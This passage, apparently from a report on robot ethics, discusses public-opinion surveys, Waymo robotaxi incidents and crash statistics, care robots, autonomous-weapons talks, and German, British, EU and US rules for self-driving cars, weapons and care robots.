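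This is more rational than it sounds. Suppose a car must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a one in six chance of dying if cars save the greater number, and a five in six chance if they protect their passengers. She therefore has good reason to want every car to save the greater number. But when she chooses her own car, she knows she will be the passenger. If everyone reasons this way, most cars will protect their passengers, and more people will die than if everyone had bought the other design.

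This result is probably the most damaging to the claim that ethical robots would win trust, because buyers may avoid a car for behaviour they call ethical. It may matter less for planners like Geisslinger's, which added only slightly to passengers' danger in simulations. A buyer who would never accept a car that might choose to kill her might still accept one that gives cyclists more room.

The Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, presented crash dilemmas to far more people. Chen and colleagues describe it as collecting roughly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Preferences, some of which concerned the age and social status of the people in danger, varied widely between cultures. A carmaker that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to choose which culture's preferences to use, and a car set to match local preferences might have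 to change its priorities at a border.

The survey is less authoritative than its size suggests. Forty million answers leave very little random error, but people who choose to visit a website about fatal crashes are not a representative sample of any country. With only two options to choose from, people also had no good way to say that age and status should not count at all, which is the position of Germany's official guidelines. Chen and colleagues report that the philosophers Nyholm and Smids had already objected in 2016 that trolley cases misdescribe driving. The designers of a risk-sharing car need to know how much extra danger people think a passenger should accept to give a cyclist another half metre of room, and they cannot learn that from someone's choice to save two pedestrians rather than one passenger.

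### What people accept and what is acceptable

Scheutz and Malle want such studies to inform the functional, moral and legal requirements for robots that can take or save lives, so that people find the robots' actions as acceptable as possible. This is reasonable up to a point, since a hospital cannot make much use of a robot that its patients fear, and designers often misjudge what will frighten people.

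But people can be wrong about what is acceptable. Raising the computer's success rate increased support for it when people compared it directly with a doctor, but made no significant difference when they judged it alone. Whether a computer ought to make such decisions cannot depend on how a survey presents the choice. Susan Anderson would rather have ethicists teach robots than rely on ordinary people, whose behaviour has "a pretty bad record", as she told the Great Bend Tribune. For this reason, she and her husband disagree with projects such as the Moral Machine, which base standards on popular consensus.

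Ethicists' judgment also has limits, since those who tested the Andersons' program disagreed about refused treatment. In care, the patient also has a special claim to decide. Her refusal matters because it is her own decision, which neither ethicists nor 524 study participants can make for her. Surveys of patients are therefore much more useful for learning what they might want a robot to ask them than as a substitute for asking.

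Public opinion has less authority when the people surveyed would impose the danger on someone else. A passenger's understandable wish to survive does not entitle her to put a cyclist at greater risk. The problem is worse in war. Bigman and Gray's participants, who lived in the United States and Canada, judged a strike on a suburb of Baghdad. Even if nearly all of them had approved of letting a computer decide, the people who lived there would have had no say.

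What people accept can also change. Most of these experiments were done before capable chatbots were part of everyday life. Bigman and Gray suggest that people in Japan, who may be more familiar with robots, might be more willing to let machines make moral decisions. Familiarity would help good robots win the trust they deserve, but it could also help bad robots win trust. If patients gradually got used to a robot that ignored their refusals, acceptance would rise in surveys even though the robot treated them no better.

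## What robots in use have done

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. Their public record is fuller than that of care robots or weapons, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA and cameras on cars, school buses and buildings often film what happens. Most of this record concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its taxis have nobody at the wheel, though remote staff can advise them.

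The cases are most useful for finding out which ethical choice arose, who or what made it, and whether a car that reasoned about ethics would have done better.

### A school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was driving towards a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road to pick up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms. Texas law required the car to stop and wait.

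A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went past, and the assistant answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hit. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published the report in March.

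The law had already settled the ethical question, since nobody thinks a driver should weigh a child's safety against a short delay. The car referred the remaining question, which was one of fact, to a person, and this is close to what many critics of moral machines recommend. Fossa doubted that companies would sell machines that keep stopping to consult people. This car did stop and wait for an answer, but the person gave the wrong one.

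The arrangement was also the reverse of Corti's, in which the program advises and the human operator decides. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice for a vehicle that is driving itself, so in Austin the program made the decision. Responsibility is harder to assign here than in the Corti example. The assistant made the mistake, the program acted on it, and the company had designed a system in which one word from the assistant could send the car past a bus. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants.

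Ethical reasoning could have helped if it had accounted for the chance that the assistant's answer was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's camera data gave a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. The chance that the signals were on and the assistant was wrong is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The chance that they were off and the assistant was right is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. After the assistant answered "No", the car's software should still have calculated a 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, chance that children were boarding. Delaying an empty car by another minute does almost no harm, so a program that weighed the possible harms would have kept it stopped.

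But engineers could get the same result with a fixed rule that forbids the car to pass until its own cameras also show the stop arms folded away. The car had plenty of time, and its designers could easily have foreseen the situation.

### The fault behind the recall

By then Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses. An incident in Atlanta prompted the first federal investigation. According to a letter from NHTSA to the company, a car came out of a side street and turned left around a stopped bus, passing close to children who were getting off. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes. In one, according to the district's letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car went by "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student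 was still in the road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and "reasoned that it should proceed".

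Of the publicly recorded cases, this one comes closest to a robot weighing duties against each other. The car had one reason to stay still and another to get out of the way, and it wrongly moved. The reason to move rested on a false assumption that the bus was about to drive on, when it was loading children. A more sophisticated ethical program with the same false assumption might have made the same mistake. A simple prohibition on passing a bus with flashing lights, of the kind that Arkin's ethical governor enforces, would have prevented the mistake as long as the car recognised the lights.

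After the repair, the updated software no longer prioritizes keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. So people settled the conflict between the two duties in advance for every car in the fleet.

The episode still supports part of the designers' argument from complexity. The features for giving way to buses had existed for some time and began to cause this problem only when engineers changed a different part of the system. Allen and colleagues warned that something like this might happen when many people build a complex machine. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions. The designers are right that nobody foresaw the behaviour, but engineers needed only a few weeks to write and install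 a rule against it once they saw it.

### Did the repair work?

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The case of the wrong answer followed in January. *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Talk1370, 2026) describes another case in Austin on 25 March, when a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus while children were boarding.

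In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a repair was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

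This suggests that the repair may have failed but doesn't prove it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the time since then includes most of a school year. If there had been ten incidents a month for two months and then three a month for eight, 24 of the 44 would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. Waymo's reply is not conclusive either, because schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if somebody catches it.

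The later incidents may also have had other causes. On 12 January, the car stopped correctly, then moved off after a person told it that the signals were not active. A rule about which duty comes first could not have prevented that. NHTSA is investigating what caused the incidents after the repair. Until it reports, nobody outside the company can say how many of them the original fault caused.

### Whether to keep the cars on the road

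On 20 November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating in the district while children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district says Waymo refused. Of all the choices in the school-bus affair, this was the most clearly a matter of ethics, and managers made it with time to think and consult others.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for taking its fleet off the road when it has proof that the cars are breaking traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

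A reasonable argument for keeping Waymo's cars on the road is that, if they are much safer than human drivers overall, replacing them with human drivers for several hours a day might lead to more injuries. Human drivers pass school buses too, and five did on 12 January. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, the company cited its overall safety record.

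But the overall record does not show who bears the danger. Passengers and other road users benefit from fewer crashes, while the danger around a school bus falls on children who have not agreed to it. Stopping service for a few hours on school days would have given up only a small part of the benefit. The district's request was reasonable, even if the risk to each child was low.

Tesla has also accepted a limit of this kind, for the sake of animals. When it moved the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm, Elon Musk said the service was not running later because the company was still working on how to avoid pets that are hard to see at night. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) quotes him on the difficulty of spotting grey kittens on grey tarmac. The limit resembles the "envelopment" that Robbins recommends, because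 it restricts when the cars work. Even an ethical driving program decides only how to drive after somebody has sent the car out.

### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, turned left and drove north with nobody on board. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the large SUV ahead, into the Waymo car's path.

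NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), relies on video from the school and the car. It gives the car's speed as 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, but does not give the speed at impact. The car braked, and the area near its front right headlight hit the girl. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by March.

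Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using its peer-reviewed model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact depends on the square of the speed, so a car at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy it would carry at 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the girl a much worse injury.

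However, the comparison is about how quickly the car braked and seems to take its earlier speed for granted. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will examine whether the car kept to posted speed limits and whether it showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver who was attentive in the ordinary sense might have slowed down on seeing a line of cars that children could get out of.

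Based on Waymo's own figures, a car going 2 mph slower might have stopped before it reached the girl. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 15² = 225, so braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped the car. This is a rough calculation from rounded speeds, and a slower car would also have arrived slightly later, when the girl would have been somewhere else.

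The difference of 2 mph is relevant because the crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. Keeping to 15 mph for another 100 metres would have added less than two seconds to the journey.

The ethical choice in Santa Monica was therefore how fast to drive past a school when parked or queuing cars might hide children, and it arose before anyone saw the girl. Goodall meant this kind of choice when he said that cars divide danger among people throughout an ordinary journey. The car's software set the speed, within limits that engineers had chosen.

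A car that explicitly weighed the risk to pedestrians against its own progress might have driven more slowly, but only if it allowed for people it could not see. A planner that adds up the risks to everyone it has detected would have left the girl out until she stepped into view. A rule keeping cars below 15 mph near schools at drop-off time would have worked without any weighing of risks, although someone would still have to decide how near. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, this was the second time in federal records that a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

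### How often they crash compared with people

A few incidents cannot show whether the cars are safer than human drivers. In the best current comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, compared roughly 50 million driverless miles with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same four cities over the same period. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*.

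Differences in how crashes are reported made this comparison difficult. IIHS estimates that people never report half of their crashes to the police, while self-driving companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. The researchers therefore went through 736 reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and events that were not crashes. They then estimated which of the rest a human driver would probably have reported. This left 22% of the original reports, 64 of which were crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver.

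Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes instead of 64. Chance could plausibly move a count of 64 to anywhere between about 50 and 80, so luck cannot explain the gap. Errors in judging which crashes people would have reported could narrow the gap, but the researchers would have had to have misjudged well over a hundred crashes to close it.

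Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though IIHS warns that the sample there was small.

Other comparisons give larger reductions. One used insurance claims, which avoids having to decide what counts as a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results. Waymo's own analysis is the most recent and covers the most driving.

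| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result for Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for damage to property, 92% fewer for injury |
| Waymo | Over 270 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

The insurance study also compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models that have modern driver assistance. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, so newer cars alone don't explain Waymo's advantage.

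Waymo says that its 95% reduction in serious crashes means 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This implies about 58 expected crashes and about three actual ones. With so few crashes, one more would noticeably change the percentage but not reverse the result.

All these figures concern one company. Firms have to report crashes but generally not mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a meaningful crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that self-driving cars and human drivers have. It therefore covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do. It also summarises an earlier study of Waymo by Kusano and colleagues, who found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at junctions.

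In 2020, IIHS feared that self-driving cars would reduce crashes by only about a third, but Waymo's cars have done considerably better. Waymo presents its cars as safe drivers, not as moral agents, and they crash much less than people do, which supports the critics in one respect. But these comparisons don't test whether more ethical reasoning would help, because there is no similar fleet that does more of it.

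They also do not fully resolve Goodall's worry that total harm might fall while one group suffers more. In December 2025 Waymo claimed 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which suggests that pedestrians have benefited too. But this is the company's own figure, and an average for all pedestrians could still hide a particular danger to children near schools.

Many of the crashes offer little opportunity for ethical choice, because a stationary car has few options when somebody hits it. Waymo reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in the first nine months or so of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, and its car was stationary in 82 of them. The newspaper also describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and the Waymo car did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In San Francisco the car was empty, and in Arizona a motorcyclist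 ran into the Waymo car and was thrown into the road.

### Care robots and weapons

Care robots rarely cause anything as visible as a crash. A more typical example is the talking doll Hyodol, where the main ethical choice is how long to wait before raising an alert, and people made that choice in advance.

Some problems with such a robot would remain even if it could choose a better delay for each owner. An owner who comes to believe that the doll worries about her is mistaken about something that may matter to her a great deal, even if nobody meant to deceive her. The alerts also make work for other people. If 1,000 dolls each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, somebody would have to check on an average of ten people a day who were well. A doll with better judgment might raise fewer false alarms, but at the risk of missing a woman who had fallen.

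Outsiders often cannot establish whether a person or the weapon itself chose a target. Wreckage may show that a drone was able to select its own target, but not whether it did so in that attack. A video of the explosion looks the same in either case. Investigators would need the orders, the operator's messages and the weapon's own log, which armies have reason to keep secret. Manufacturers may exaggerate how much a weapon does by itself, and an army accused of an unlawful killing may understate it. The records that Arkin's governor keeps would help the public only if the army released them.

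### What incident records leave out

Even the record for cars is incomplete. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a news report. When it opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, it thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week. Waymo found the first known case of the software fault through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. Investigators could describe the events of 12 January so exactly partly because the school bus carried cameras that film passing vehicles. A similar pass in front of a bus without cameras might leave no record outside the company.

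The reported totals differ. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the software fault, while the Austin district had counted 20 by 1 December. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a small news site, says that NHTSA's filing for the November inquiry lists only eight citations from Austin and that the total number of incidents is confidential. The public therefore knows that most of the incidents came after the repair, but not how many there were.

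Counting incidents without counting miles is also misleading. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but it had put more cars on the road. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines a public database of AI incidents with the miles self-driving cars drove in California. It finds 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. It warns against reading much into this comparison, because the database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police. The incidents also come from several places, while the miles are only from California.

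Harm that a robot prevents seldom appears in any record. If a Waymo car brakes for a child and misses her by a metre, there is no crash to report. Waymo says its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, which is the difference between the number they had and an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt.

Most importantly here, incident reports leave out ordinary choices that end without harm. A car that passes a cyclist with half a metre to spare instead of a metre imposes a risk on him, but if he is unhurt, nobody files a report. In Santa Monica, the car doing 17 mph past a queue outside a school would have attracted no attention if no child had run out. Because incident reports would miss most ethical choices, critics cannot infer from the scarcity of recorded dilemmas that robots seldom face them. Designers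 also lack evidence, and can't show that a car's own reasoning would improve these choices until companies disclose how their cars make them now.

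## What laws and official policies ask for

Governments have had to write rules for robots without knowing how often robots face ethical choices. Most require either that a person make these choices or only that the robot be safe. Germany's rules for driverless cars come closest to requiring the robot itself to choose ethically.

### Germany's order of priorities

In 2017, a commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. Chen and colleagues describe them as the first such guidelines from a government. Under the rules, human life comes before property, so a car that must hit either a pedestrian or a parked van should hit the van. If somebody is bound to be hurt, the program may not choose between people by their age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

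The commission was less definite about whether the number of people hurt should matter. It rejected setting one victim off against another, but allowed that programming cars to reduce the total number of injuries might be justifiable. These views may be compatible, because a general policy of fewer injuries lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger, whereas a car that steers at one bystander to save two others sacrifices a particular person. The commission also thought that real dilemmas depend too much on circumstances for anyone to program an answer beyond ethical dispute. It would therefore be wary of Formosa and Ryan's car, which counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest.

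German constitutional law helps explain this caution. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the air force could not shoot down a hijacked airliner carrying innocent passengers, even to save people on the ground, because that would violate the passengers' dignity.

In 2021 the German parliament put some of these ideas into a binding law on driverless cars in approved areas. Each car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. When every option would harm a legally protected interest, the system must consider the importance of the interests at stake, with human life ranked highest. If every option would endanger someone, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

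The law requires the program to apply an ethical ranking that the legislature chose. Geisslinger's risk-sharing planner would probably satisfy most of the law's requirements, since its harm formula ignores age, gender and damage to property. It is less clear whether the planner may give less weight to harm to people who are responsible for a danger. Running into the road is conduct rather than a personal characteristic, but a court might hesitate to accept that distinction if the runner were a child.

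The priorities apply only when harm is unavoidable, so they would not settle whether a car on a narrow road should pass a cyclist at a distance of one metre or a metre and a half. For such choices, the German law relies on traffic rules and the general duty to prevent harm, which leaves engineers to make most of what Goodall considers ethical decisions.

The same law also leaves some decisions to a person. Every driverless car needs a technical supervisor, who can switch it off remotely. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example because a branch blocks its lane, it must stop safely, propose a way round and send the supervisor enough data to decide. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must stop instead of carrying it out.

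This last duty would help in cases like the one in Austin, where a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off. The duty to check would have been a reason for the car to stay where it was. The check works only if the car's own software detects the danger, but the law at least allows for mistakes by the human.

### Careful and competent driving in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act also requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which should aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for their use to make British roads safer overall. The Act does not rank harms.

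A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British law treats driving below the careful and competent standard as an offence. A car that only matched the general crash rate could therefore fail to meet that standard.

The British standard could also reveal faults that don't show up in crash statistics. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but no careful driver would pass a school bus while children were boarding. In Santa Monica, inspectors applying the standard could ask how fast a careful driver would have gone past the school.

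The standard's effect depends on whether ministers apply it to each manoeuvre or to a car's whole record. The Act refers to a level of safety, which suggests the whole record. But roads could become safer overall while more cyclists are injured, as Goodall warned, unless the principles protect particular groups. Ministers therefore still have to decide how to share out danger, an ethical question that the Act presents as one of safety.

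The Act is clearer about responsibility. A company is responsible for how its authorised car drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car behaves while it drives itself. This keeps responsibility with people, as critics such as Johnson want, without blaming someone for driving they did not control.

The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

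### Two more years of talks on weapons

Governments find it much harder to agree about weapons. From 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November, they met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Many governments wanted to start negotiating a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

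Instead, the conference gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an "instrument", a word deliberately chosen to leave open whether the document would be binding. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the document will set out how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement that law. In 2028 the experts must also recommend whether states should adopt the document as a binding protocol.

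Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The outcome lies between the main proposals, which 日本時事新聞 describes.

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
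| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| The conference's decision | A document whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The decision makes some progress. Under their previous mandate, from 2023, the experts could only collect elements that such a document might contain. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement". The UN Secretary-General, however, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

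### Who wants a treaty

Russia sees no need for new law on autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate argued that existing humanitarian law fully covers them and that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions. He accepted that people must control the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. He also claimed that the weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war.

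The United States also opposes a binding treaty, but it proposed a detailed alternative. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. Like Russia, the United States argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armies use them properly.

Both governments make a version of Arkin's argument, with the same gap in the evidence. The American point about updating is stronger, because a detailed treaty could be out of date before enough states ratify it. But a general ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict would need little updating.

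Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a protocol with a deadline. Austria's delegate argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle questions that ten years of discussion had left open. Panama's delegate doubted that more of the same meetings were worth the money, and suggested cutting them to five days a year if states were not going to negotiate. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but, according to the United Nations transcript, was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. That might be the most realistic compromise, since states could put the few firm prohibitions into a treaty and keep the technical detail somewhere easier to change.

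The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations at once. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. A ban on targeting people would partly answer the objection that a machine's decision to kill offends human dignity. It would have protected the soldiers at the funeral in Arkin's simulation, but might still have allowed the attack on the convoy, because the targets were vehicles.

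Most states support a treaty. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the convention's members to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The conference could not even adopt its agenda. Human Rights Watch (2026), which had joined other campaigners in asking for a one-year negotiating mandate, accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

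The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so supporters could negotiate there instead. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had identified this option before the conference, according to A News. States opposed to landmines similarly agreed a ban outside the convention in the 1990s. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if the United States and Russia stayed out, it would restrain two of the most powerful armies only through political pressure.

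### How much a person must decide

The experts had already agreed on much by consensus in September, and the November conference endorsed it. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. As 日本時事新聞 explains, this excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. A missile that flies itself to a bridge an officer has chosen would not count.

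For weapons that do count, the experts require control and human judgment, and they say people cannot pass responsibility to the machine. States should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit the targets, area and duration of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgment.

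None of this requires a person to approve each strike. Italy's delegate pointed out in September that people may exercise judgment and control indirectly. An officer could decide at 8 am that a drone may attack tanks within a certain ten-kilometre square until noon, and the drone could then select the tanks. As with Arkin's governor, people set the limits before the mission, so the limits may not suit what happens later. For example, villagers fleeing the fighting might enter the square at 10 am, two hours after the officer's decision.

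The text would therefore be much stronger if it strictly limited how unpredictable a weapon may be. In an August working paper, the ICRC pointed to a draft clause against using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later complained that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had forced late changes and important paragraphs had disappeared.

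The US Defense Department has its own rule, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander who understands a weapon and decides when and where to release it may have exercised enough judgment.

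The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops use them. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could be fatal. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The department has to test the weapons realistically, including against enemies who try to interfere with them. A weapon should also attack only within the period and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or request further instructions.

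These reviews could catch a badly designed weapon before it killed anyone. But the directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without approval from Congress or any other country. Supporters want a treaty partly because it would be harder to abandon. That is probably also one reason the United States does not want one.

### What a care robot has to satisfy

A care robot is subject to several sets of rules, and which ones apply depends first on whether it is a medical device. Under EU law, that depends on the purpose its maker intends. A robot sold to monitor an illness or help with treatment generally qualifies, but a talking doll sold for companionship may not, even if families come to rely on it to alert them when something is wrong.

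The manufacturer of a medical device must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. It must first make the design safe, then add guards and alarms, and then warn users. The remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients.

These rules are sensible for a drawer that might open for the wrong patient, but they give little guidance on what a robot should do when a patient refuses a tablet. A robot that pestered patients until they gave in might score well on benefit and risk, because more of them would take their medicine. A competent adult's right to refuse comes mainly from the law on consent to treatment, which legislators and courts wrote for doctors and nurses. A hospital that used a robot to wear patients down could be breaking that law, but the designer couldn't work out how many reminders are too many from a list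 of device hazards.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI in any medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The maker must keep technical records and manage risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the Act gives a patient's autonomy more weight than device law does.

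A revision of the Act that entered into force in July 2026 postponed those high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical robots.

Oversight also takes staff time. Giving a nurse a stop button can satisfy the rule in principle, but if she is looking after 40 residents at 3 am, she may not notice that the robot needs to be stopped.

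ISO 13482 is a safety standard for robots that are not medical devices. Its 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things, help people move, or carry people. It deals with hazards such as collisions, unstable loads and batteries, and treats wrong decisions by the robot as a possible cause of injury. A robot that ignored its owner's wishes without endangering anyone would cause few of the harms the standard was written to prevent.

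The British standard BS 8611, published in 2016 and revised in 2023, covers more of what worries ethicists. It recommends that designers look for ethical hazards much as they look for physical ones. The ethical hazards include deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on the robot. A designer following the standard would have to consider whether the owner of a talking doll might believe that the doll worries about her. Under BS 8611, people, not robots, are the responsible agents, so designers are expected to do the ethical thinking before the robot leaves the factory. This is close to van Wynsberghe's approach, but the standard is only guidance, and a company can ignore it unless a customer or regulator insists.

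### Why the demands differ

None of these laws and policies calls for a robot to work out its own ethics. The table sorts them by their main demand, although several make more than one demand.

| Text | Main demand | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| German commission's rules, 2017 | The robot applies ethical priorities that people have set | Advisory |
| German law on autonomous driving, 2021 | The robot applies ethical priorities that people have set | Binding |
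| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety | Binding, but to take full effect in stages |
| Geneva experts' elements, 2026 | A person chooses, possibly in advance | Not binding |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | A person chooses, possibly in advance | Binding within the US Defense Department |
| EU medical-device law | Safety | Binding |
| EU AI Act | A person can intervene | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed |
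| ISO 13482 | Safety | Voluntary standard |
| BS 8611 | Designers choose in advance | Voluntary guidance |

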